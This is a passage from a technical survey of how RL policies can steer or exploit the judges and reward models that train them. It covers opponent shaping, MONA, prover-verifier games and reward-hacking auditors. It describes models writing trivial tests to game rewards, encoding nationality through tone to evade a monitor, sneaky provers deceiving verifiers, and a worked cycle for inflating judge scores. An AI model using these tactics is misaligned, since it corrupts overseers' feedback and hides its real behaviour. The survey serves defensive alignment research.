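These experiments use no reaction term, so the same problem could arise in a pipeline whose policy updates are myopic. If a developer runs several copies of iterated RLHF, each with its own reward model, and keeps the copy with the highest final judge score, that selection favors policies that happened to make their judges lenient. Comparing the copies by fresh human ratings, or with a judge that none of them helped to train, would remove this pressure. The correlation effect seems less likely within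 a round of RLHF because the same frozen judge scores all the answers. The evidence also comes from very small learners. The policy in the prisoner's dilemma test had one parameter, and the experimenters designed the test to make the hidden incentive easy to find.

### Shaping an opponent that learns

Research on opponent shaping supplies the clearest measurements of what an agent gains by influencing another agent's training. Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), which Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018, is in effect one-step unrolling between two players. If the players have parameters x and y and rewards R₁ and R₂, the first player updates x to raise

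R₁(x, y + η∇yR₂(x, y))

and differentiates through the opponent's expected step. An opponent that treats the other player as fixed is called a naive learner.

*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) extended the horizon with a method called M-FOS, which treats each full game as one move in a larger game. After each game, a second-level policy picks the strategy for the next one. This policy is trained to raise its total reward over 100 opponent updates. M-FOS does not need to know the opponent's learning rule or differentiate through it.

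These methods were tested on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets −1 per round if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets −3.

| First player | Second player | First player's average | Second player's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Naive | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LOLA | LOLA | −1.09 | −1.09 |
| LOLA | Naive | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| M-FOS | M-FOS | −1.01 | −1.01 |
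| M-FOS | Naive | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| M-FOS | LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |

Two foresighted players of the same type came close to full cooperation, while two naive learners defected almost all the time. Against a naive learner, M-FOS scored far higher than it would have under mutual cooperation, and its opponent scored lower than under mutual defection. M-FOS copied the opponent's last move until the opponent became cooperative. It then alternated between defecting and an extortion-like strategy, which makes cooperation the opponent's best reply but gives the extortioner most of the benefit.

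Part of this gain came from the naive learner's slow adjustment. But M-FOS also averaged −0.71 against an opponent that could see its next strategy and compute a near-exact best reply. Even an opponent that replies almost optimally can therefore lose out if it ignores how its replies will affect the other player's choices.

Cooperation between foresighted players is less dependable than the table suggests. M-FOS reached it through a schedule that began with naive opponents and gradually replaced them with other M-FOS players. Its result against LOLA also depended on the optimizer. A genetic algorithm produced the −0.73 in the table, while PPO produced about −1.03 for each player. In Chicken, where two players who both refuse to swerve lose 100 each, two LOLA players averaged −85.96 because each tried to make the other yield and neither did.

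Later shaping methods also exploited naive learners. In *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023), every shaping method reached extortion-like policies in the prisoner's dilemma. One also won 0.9 per step in matching pennies, a zero-sum game whose equilibrium payoff is 0. Foresight helped even there because the opponent kept learning without settling at its best response. The agents in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) also learned to extort naive learners into unequal cooperation. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) sets up the same contest between language models, with a shaper that updates only after observing several of its opponent's updates.

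Extortion works because the opponent has payoffs of its own and prefers a poor bargain to mutual defection. A reward model only fits labels, so a policy cannot influence it with offers or threats. The reward model does resemble a naive learner, since its updates are predictable and take no account of how the policy will exploit them. Only the gain from a judge that lags behind could carry over from these results, and its size would depend on how quickly correct labels reach the judge.

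### Shortening the policy's horizon

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, proposes replacing the policy's foresight with an overseer's. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with the rewards that follow it. MONA credits an action only with its immediate reward and an approval score, which is the overseer's prediction of how useful the action will be later. The policy can still learn long plans, but only those whose steps look useful to the overseer.

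The MONA paper uses a causal diagram of the training process to prove that a MONA agent, when choosing an action, has no incentive to control later states or rewards. An ordinary agent may have an incentive to control all of them. A MONA agent still has an incentive to manipulate the approval it receives for the current action.

In the MONA paper's coding experiment, a language model first writes ten test cases for a programming task, then writes a program that must pass them. The reward for the tests depends on whether they are correct, not on how thoroughly they check the program. A model trained normally learned to write correct but trivial tests, which made the reward for passing them easy to get. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did poorly on separate, high-quality tests. A model trained with MONA got a lower measured reward but wrote better programs, even though both methods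 received the same feedback. The paper plots ten training runs of each method.

In the second experiment, the model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The experimenters constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while cash flow did so 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The normally trained model learned to signal nationality through tone, for example by describing the same finances more doubtfully when the applicant was English than when the applicant was Welsh. Changing only the nationality sharply reduced the accuracy of its decisions. The MONA model's decisions did not depend on nationality, and its reward was about the highest possible without that information.

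In a third, grid-based experiment, a camera was meant to end the task after one delivery, but the agent could block it and collect a second reward. Agents with longer horizons were more likely to learn to do this.

The coding task resembles influence over a judge because the policy writes the tests that decide its later score. However, this influence works through the sum of rewards within a single episode, not through retraining a judge. In iterated RLHF, an ordinary policy update already gives no credit for changing the next reward model, so MONA would add protection mainly in episodes long enough for the policy's early actions to affect its later evaluation. An outer loop that selected policies by their final scores could bring the incentive back, as it did for the myopic learners of Krueger and colleagues.

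MONA also has substantial costs:

- It gives up strategies that the overseer cannot recognize as good. Farquhar and colleagues cite Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a mistake to experts and turned out to be brilliant.
- It does not prevent reward hacks that need only one step, such as a program that hard-codes the expected test outputs. Developers have to keep each step small enough to evaluate.
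- The approval must not depend on observed outcomes. When the experimenters based it on the decision that a frozen copy of the model made from each loan summary, the policy again learned to signal nationality, this time to the frozen copy.

Farquhar and colleagues propose MONA for future systems whose strategies people can no longer evaluate reliably. They do not recommend it for current systems, where they expect monitoring to catch most reward hacking.

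### When correct labels make steering unprofitable

Defenders of foresight can reply that the career example lacks an independent standard of correctness, which reward models usually have. A parent's answer defines the child's reward function, so nothing can show that the answer was wrong. People who label a policy's outputs, however, are supposed to report a value that exists independently of the judge. Gauthier and colleagues rely on such labels when they argue that a foresighted policy corrects itself.

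The reply is sound under the conditions given earlier that keep score inflation at zero, including an unpenalized intercept and training the judge to convergence on the policy's current outputs. The policy can still influence which judge it gets, so the learning process is riggable, but the policy gains nothing from that influence unless its outputs improve.

The true value must also be something the policy can't change. Gauthier and colleagues' theory assumes that each answer has a fixed utility. Krueger and colleagues point out that a system trained on human feedback could improve its performance by making people's preferences easier to satisfy. Accurate labels would then record the changed preferences, so the judge would have no error to correct.

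The reply also assumes that the judge has responded to the policy's outputs before it scores them. In practice, the current judge scores new outputs before retraining on them. The following calculation shows how a policy that plans over several rounds could exploit this delay. It extends the two-prompt example and is not a published result.

Let the answer to prompt B be worth −0.1b, and give the judge an intercept and correct labels. A policy that always chooses a = 1 and b = 0 earns a score of 0.5 per round, which is also its true value and the best available. Now suppose that the policy alternates between these outputs and a = b = 1:

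1. After a round with a = 1 and b = 0, the retrained judge has w = 1 and c = 0.
2. The policy switches to a = b = 1. The judge scores these outputs at 1, although they are worth 0.45 on average.
3. Gradient descent on the new labels lowers w to 0.725 and c to −0.275.
4. The policy returns to a = 1 and b = 0, which now scores only 0.0875, and the cycle repeats.

The average score is 0.544, higher than the honest policy's 0.5, while the average true value falls to 0.475. The reaction term alone would not produce this cycle, because it assumes the judge has already adjusted. A method such as M-FOS, which plans across many of its opponent's updates, could find the cycle, as could an outer loop that selected policies by their total score.

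Retraining the judge on the last two rounds together removes the gain, because the average score over the cycle then equals the average true value. But the policy can respond with a longer cycle of two rounds of a = 1 and b = 0 followed by two rounds of a = b = 1, which raises its average score to 0.53.

Keeping every past output in the judge's training data doesn't solve the problem either, because training eventually ends. If the policy behaves honestly for the first half of a long run and then switches to a = b = 1, its average score is about 0.63. Fresh labels on the final outputs would reveal the switch, because the judge would still score those outputs at 0.63 when they are worth only 0.45.

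## Training in which the judge moves first

A policy gains from influencing its judge only if the judge later retrains on the policy's outputs. That gain disappears when the judge, or the person who designs it, commits to a scoring rule first and the policy then trains against that fixed rule. The judge can also allow for exploitation in advance by adopting a rule that still works after a policy has trained against it. How well this works depends on how accurately the judge or its designer predicts the policy's response.

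### Prover-verifier games

Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, studied a judge that answers yes-or-no questions it may be too weak to solve alone. This judge, the verifier, sees a problem and a message about it from the policy, a stronger network called the prover. The verifier's loss is −log of the probability it gives to the correct answer. The prover's loss is −log of the probability the verifier gives to "yes", whatever the correct answer is. The two therefore cooperate when the correct answer is "yes" and conflict when it is "no".

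In a good outcome, the verifier checks messages in such a way that some prover can always convince it when the answer is "yes" (completeness) and no prover can convince it when the answer is "no" (soundness). Anil and colleagues compared eight versions of the game, which differ in which player fixes its strategy first and in when the problem appears.

| Order of events | Does every equilibrium give a sound and complete protocol? | What can go wrong |
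|---|---|---|
| Verifier commits before it sees the problem, prover responds (two versions) | Yes | Nothing |
| Both commit at once, then the problem appears | No | The verifier ignores the prover |
| Prover commits, verifier responds, then the problem appears | No | The prover hides information |
| The problem appears before the verifier commits (four versions) | No | The verifier adopts a constant answer that happens to be right |

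When the prover leads, it anticipates the verifier's training and makes its messages useless. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone", after a disinformation tactic. Suppose that half the answers are "yes" and that the verifier cannot solve any problem on its own. If the messages carry no information, the verifier's best response is to always give "yes" a probability of 0.5, and the prover's loss is 0.69. If the prover instead sends a valid proof whenever one exists, the verifier learns to answer "yes" with, say, 99% probability when it sees a proof and 1% when it doesn't. The prover's loss is then 0.01 on half the problems and 4.6 on the other half, an average of 2.3.

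In this example, the verifier has correct labels and trains to its best response, but the prover still gains from what the verifier fails to learn because the prover's objective uses the logarithm of the verifier's probability of "yes". A fully trained verifier gives "yes" an average probability of 0.5 whatever the prover does, so a prover that maximized the plain average would score the same whether it helped the verifier or hid information from it.

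When the verifier leads, it can always lower its loss by replacing a flawed protocol with a sound and complete one, because the prover will respond with correct proofs. This requires that the verifier can represent such a protocol and that the prover finds its best response. If both choose their strategies at the same time, a useless prover and a verifier that ignores it can form a Nash equilibrium, since neither gains by changing alone.

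Anil and colleagues trained the prover and verifier with ordinary alternating updates, because training with the verifier as leader required gradients through the prover's response, which took too much computation. They justified this by arguing that every equilibrium with a leading verifier is also a Nash equilibrium. They then froze the verifier and attacked it, both by training the prover further and by optimizing individual messages directly. High accuracy during training would have been poor evidence of robustness, since a verifier can succeed by detecting an accidental pattern in its current prover's messages.

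On one task, the prover saw a single bit and argued that it was 1, and it could send a token proving the claim only when the claim was true. On the other, the verifier had to identify the color of a small plus sign in a 10 × 10 image but could inspect only part of the image, so it relied on the prover to show it where to look. Verifiers trained in the game resisted essentially all false claims on both tasks, with a worst score of 0.99 out of 1, while verifiers trained with a cooperative prover scored 0. These are toy problems with a known checking procedure, and Anil and colleagues acknowledge that there might be false proofs their attacks failed to find.

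### Verifiers for mathematical solutions

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to language models in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. The prover writes solutions to grade-school math problems, and a smaller model scores how likely each solution is to be correct. The paper proves that an equilibrium in which the verifier leads exists exactly when a sound and complete protocol exists, provided the prover can be any function from problems to solutions.

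One round of training has two phases:

1. Train a verifier to rank correct solutions above incorrect ones, using solutions from the original prover and from the provers of earlier rounds.
2. Freeze the verifier and train a prover that plays two roles. In its "helpful" role it earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in its "sneaky" role for incorrect solutions that do.

An answer checker supplies the labels, so convincing the verifier never changes what counts as correct. Both models restart from the same initial weights in every round, and only the verifier's training data changes. A prover that made the next verifier more lenient would therefore be reset before it could earn reward from it, which removes much of the incentive to steer the verifier.

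The trained verifier still falls short of the leader in the theorem. It learns from past provers, so it is prepared for the next one only to the extent that the new prover repeats their tricks. Kirchner and colleagues tested this by training new provers solely to deceive each verifier. Over five rounds, these attacks generally needed more and more training steps to succeed. After the initial round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against a verifier with 1% of the prover's pretraining compute. Against a verifier with 0.1%, two of the three kinds of attack kept succeeding until round 4.

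Training became unstable when the verifier had 0.01% of the prover's compute. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust in later rounds, perhaps because a similar prover can more easily simulate its mistakes. Kirchner and colleagues couldn't rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause.

They also gave solutions to people who had 45 seconds to judge each one. When they trained a prover for correctness alone, its solutions became hard to judge, and late in training many were unintelligible. The helpful prover's solutions ended up as easy to judge as the original model's. It solved more problems than the original model but fewer than the prover trained for correctness alone. The sneaky prover's solutions became harder for people to catch over the rounds, though this result came from a pilot study with acknowledged design flaws.

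A variant of the experiment is closer to iterated RLHF. The prover had no roles, its only reward was the verifier's score, and each round continued until fewer than 20% of its solutions were correct. The next verifier then trained on correct and incorrect solutions from the whole run. Later verifiers generally withstood more optimization before accuracy collapsed, so deliberately breaking a judge and training its successor on the results makes the successor harder to exploit. The same flawed pilot study found no significant change in how well people could judge the solutions.

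All of this relies on known answers, and Kirchner and colleagues expect the method to be less relevant where correct labels are too expensive to collect. They used one fairly easy dataset, expanded with 100,000 synthetic problems.

### The slower player leads

A verifier that stays fixed for thousands of prover steps is a leader because of that schedule. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) covers a related setting, in which a decision-maker deploys a predictive model and people adjust their data to get a better result, as when loan applicants open extra credit cards to raise their credit scores. Earlier work assumed that people adapt instantly. Zrnic and colleagues let both sides learn over time and found that the side that updates less often becomes the leader, because the faster side comes close to its best response between the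 slower side's updates.

A platform that retrains constantly therefore lets its users act as the leader. Zrnic and colleagues cite ride-hailing drivers who logged off together, waited for the fast-learning pricing algorithm to detect a shortage, and logged back on once fares had risen.

A decision-maker has to do more than move slowly to lead well. The slow decision-maker in the theorem deploys slightly varied models, waits for people to adapt to each, and moves toward those with lower loss after the adaptation. It doesn't need a formula for people's behavior, but each trial takes a full round. For a model with d parameters, the bound on its average excess loss shrinks as √d/T^(1/4) over T rounds. Ignoring constants, the bound for a model with a million parameters would reach 1 only after about a trillion rounds.

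In ordinary iterated RLHF, the reward model is also updated less often than the policy, which takes thousands of steps between reward model retrainings. The reward model therefore moves first, as a leader does. But developers fit it to answers they have already collected, not to those the next policy will give, so its training doesn't account for how the policy will respond to it.

The decision-maker may also prefer to follow. In one example, a model predicts an outcome by multiplying a feature by a weight, and the correct weight is 1. People want high predictions, and they can all raise their feature by any amount m up to a limit B. The decision-maker's best response to a shift of m is a weight of 1/(1 + m²), so the shift raises the average prediction by m/(1 + m²), which is largest at m = 1.

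| With B = 2 | Shift chosen | People's gain | Decision-maker's excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-maker leads | 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| People lead | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

People who move first limit their manipulation because they know that more of it would make the model discount the feature, a concern that disappears if they move second, when the weight is already fixed. Both sides prefer that people move first when B exceeds 1, and otherwise the two orders give the same result.

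This advantage depends on the model having no intercept. With an intercept, the decision-maker could subtract the common shift in either order, so people would gain nothing and the decision-maker would have no excess loss. Zrnic and colleagues also studied logistic regression, where only people with a negative label can shift their features and a constant can't simply cancel the shift. They proved that neither side does worse when people lead. In simulations with B = 2, both sides did clearly better when people led if 10% or 50% of labels were positive, but not if 90% were.

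The opposite advice applies to the prover-verifier game because a prover that leads hides the evidence the verifier needs, whereas people in the regression example manipulate less when they lead.

### Designing a reward around the policy's response

A designer can also lead by choosing the reward function itself. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *PARL*, treat reward learning this way. The reward model has parameters φ, the policy trains to its best response θ*(φ), and the designer evaluates the trajectories τ, or sequences of states and actions, that the trained policy produces. If U(τ) is the evaluation, the designer's gradient, apart from a regularization term, is

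E[∇φ U(τ)] + E[U(τ) · Σ ∇φ log π(a|s)]

where π is the trained policy and the sum runs over the steps of the trajectory. Standard reward learning keeps only the first average, as though the trajectories would stay the same. The other average is a reaction term with the roles reversed, and it credits the reward model for changing what the policy does. Computing it requires dθ*/dφ, which involves the inverse Hessian of the policy's objective. Chakraborty and colleagues also assume that each reward function has a single best policy. On simulated robot tasks, they report needing up to 63% fewer samples than existing methods.

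The designer's objective, U, matters as much as the gradient. In the RLHF version of PARL, U is the log-likelihood that the reward model assigns to people's choices between two trajectories from the same policy. If the policy is reliably good, the trajectories may be so alike that people choose at random, and the best attainable log-likelihood is −0.69. If the policy is erratic and people prefer one trajectory 95% of the time, the log-likelihood can reach −0.20. The reaction term can therefore, in principle, favor reward functions that keep the policy erratic, much as a critic that leads can lower its error by avoiding outcomes that are hard to predict. The general form of PARL avoids this problem if the designer has an independent measure of the policy's value.

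Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, avoid the Hessian by using an exact formula for the policy's best response to a reward r under a KL penalty of strength β. The formula multiplies the base model's probability for each answer by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1.

In their example, a model gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the slanted answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2, and β is 1. Using those values as the reward raises the neutral answer's share only to 23%, for an average value of 1.23. Rewards of 0 and 3 raise the share to 69% and the average value to 1.69. The second reward does better because it exaggerates the user's preference, which offsets the base model's bias toward the slanted answer. A judge that moves first may therefore do best with scores that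 differ from the user's true values.

Without a limit on rewards, the designer would keep exaggerating them and could push the policy into poor or incoherent text that the reward model still scores highly. Wang and colleagues therefore cap rewards between 0 and B, which also bounds how far the policy can move. Under the cap, the best reward gives B to every answer worth more than a threshold and 0 to every answer worth less. The threshold is the policy's average value after it responds to that same reward, which is 1.69 in the example with B = 3. The designer can estimate it for each prompt from a few sampled answers (ten in the experiments). Because a sharp cutoff is fragile, the practical version uses a smooth curve instead.

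They tested the method on systems that adjust a model's word choices as it writes, without retraining it. On one dataset of requests for help, Qwen3-8B scored 2.76 unaided, 3.23 when an existing method used the unmodified reward, and 3.33 with the shaped reward. The method had the highest score in every setting they reported, though the scores came from the same reward model that guided the writing. GPT-4 rated its answers at least as good as the unshaped version's in about 67% of comparisons. Because this counts ties as successes, two identical systems would also reach 67% if a third of comparisons were ties.

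The formula predicts the policy's response exactly only if the policy is optimized as strongly as the designer expects. The following calculation, which is not in the paper, shows the harm from a wrong prediction. Let three answers be worth 1, 2 and 3, with base probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and let B = 3 and β = 1. The best threshold is 1.76, so the two better answers get the full reward.

| Reward | Average value if the policy responds as predicted | Average value if training overwhelms the KL penalty |
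|---|---|---|
| User's own values | 1.32 | 3.0 |
| Threshold reward | 1.76 | 2.1 |

The threshold reward does better against the weakly optimized policy it was designed for but worse against a stronger one, because it does not distinguish a good answer from the best one.

### An auditor trained against a hacker

A designer who has no formula for the policy's response can train a stand-in for the policy and see what it does. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) does this with two new models and a frozen reward model. A "Hacker" language model learns to get high scores from the reward model, and an "Auditor" learns to tell the Hacker's exploitative answers from good ones. The Auditor uses the reward model's internal activations instead of its final score. The Hacker loses reward when the Auditor detects an exploit,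 so both improve together.

Beigi and colleagues then freeze the Auditor and train an ordinary policy. The policy's reward is the reward model's score times Aᵞ, where A is the Auditor's estimate of the probability that the answer is genuine and γ is 2 or 3. When γ = 2, an answer with A = 0.9 keeps 81% of its score, and one with A = 0.2 keeps 4%. The scores must be positive, because multiplying a negative score by Aᵞ would move it closer to zero and so raise the reward for a suspicious answer.

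They tested it on sycophancy, padding (needlessly long answers) and programs that cheat their tests. The results for Llama-3.1-8B were typical of the three language models:

| Measure | Before RLHF | Ordinary RLHF | Reward model retrained on Hacker's answers | Frozen Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy rate (%) | 34.1 | 67.6 | 43.1 | 36.4 |
| Helpfulness score | 44.8 | 79.2 | 70.4 | 78.6 |
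| Answer length (tokens) | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |
| Programs that cheat (%) | 3.8 | 56.9 | 32.3 | 18.4 |
| Programs that pass separate tests (%) | 31.6 | 37.1 | 36.8 | 38.4 |

Retraining the reward model on the Hacker's answers achieved much of the reduction, so a large part of the benefit comes from finding the exploits in advance. Beigi and colleagues attribute the Auditor's further advantage to continuous checking during training, as opposed to the one-time repair of retraining the reward model. But the Auditor is also frozen at that stage, so its access to the internal activations is a likelier explanation. Among high-scoring answers, the reward model's average scores were 0.91 for good answers and 0.89 for exploitative ones, while the Auditor's were 0.89 and 0.21.

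Beigi and colleagues expect the frozen Auditor to hold up because the Hacker tried harder to evade it than an ordinary policy would. However, the ordinary policy also earns more when the Auditor's confidence rises, so it too has some incentive to evade the Auditor. The Auditor misclassified between 4% and 9% of answers of each kind, and further training could lead the policy toward the exploits the Auditor misses.

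The protection also depends on which kind of exploit the Hacker found. Auditors trained on either sycophancy or padding scored 0.75 to 0.77 on the other, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Scores fell to between 0.55 and 0.62 when either the training or the test involved cheating programs.

### What a committed judge cannot correct

The two-prompt example shows that commitment has limits even when the designer predicts the policy perfectly. The judge scores every output as w times the output, while the true value is a on prompt A and −0.1b on prompt B. Any positive w leads the policy to choose a = b = 1, and any negative w leads it to choose zero for both. A designer who fixes w to maximize true value therefore picks a positive w and gets 0.45. A policy that moved first and anticipated the judge's retraining reached 0.481 against this judge, and 0.5 against one with an intercept, because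 its choices could give the judge more information about the two prompts.

If the answer to prompt B is worth +0.1b instead, the policy trained against the committed judge reaches the best possible value, 0.55, compared with 0.524 for the foresighted policy. A committed judge also stops the earlier strategy of alternating between honest and overrated outputs from working, because that strategy depended on retraining to restore the judge's inflated scores.

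These results assume that the judge commits in order to maximize true value. If it commits in order to minimize its own prediction error, it does best with a negative w. The policy then outputs zero on both prompts, and the judge predicts the true value of zero perfectly. There is no score inflation, but the true loss equals the value of the best policy.

Fixing the judge in advance also leaves its unforeseen errors in place. In Gao and colleagues' experiments with a frozen judge, true value eventually fell. Training a judge on likely exploits can delay that decline, as it did for Kirchner and colleagues' verifiers, but a test of 8,000 steps is weak evidence about a longer run. Developers can stop early or retrain the judge. If they retrain the judge and continue with the same policy, the policy can influence the judge again. Restarting the policy each time avoids this, but the policy must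 then be trained again.
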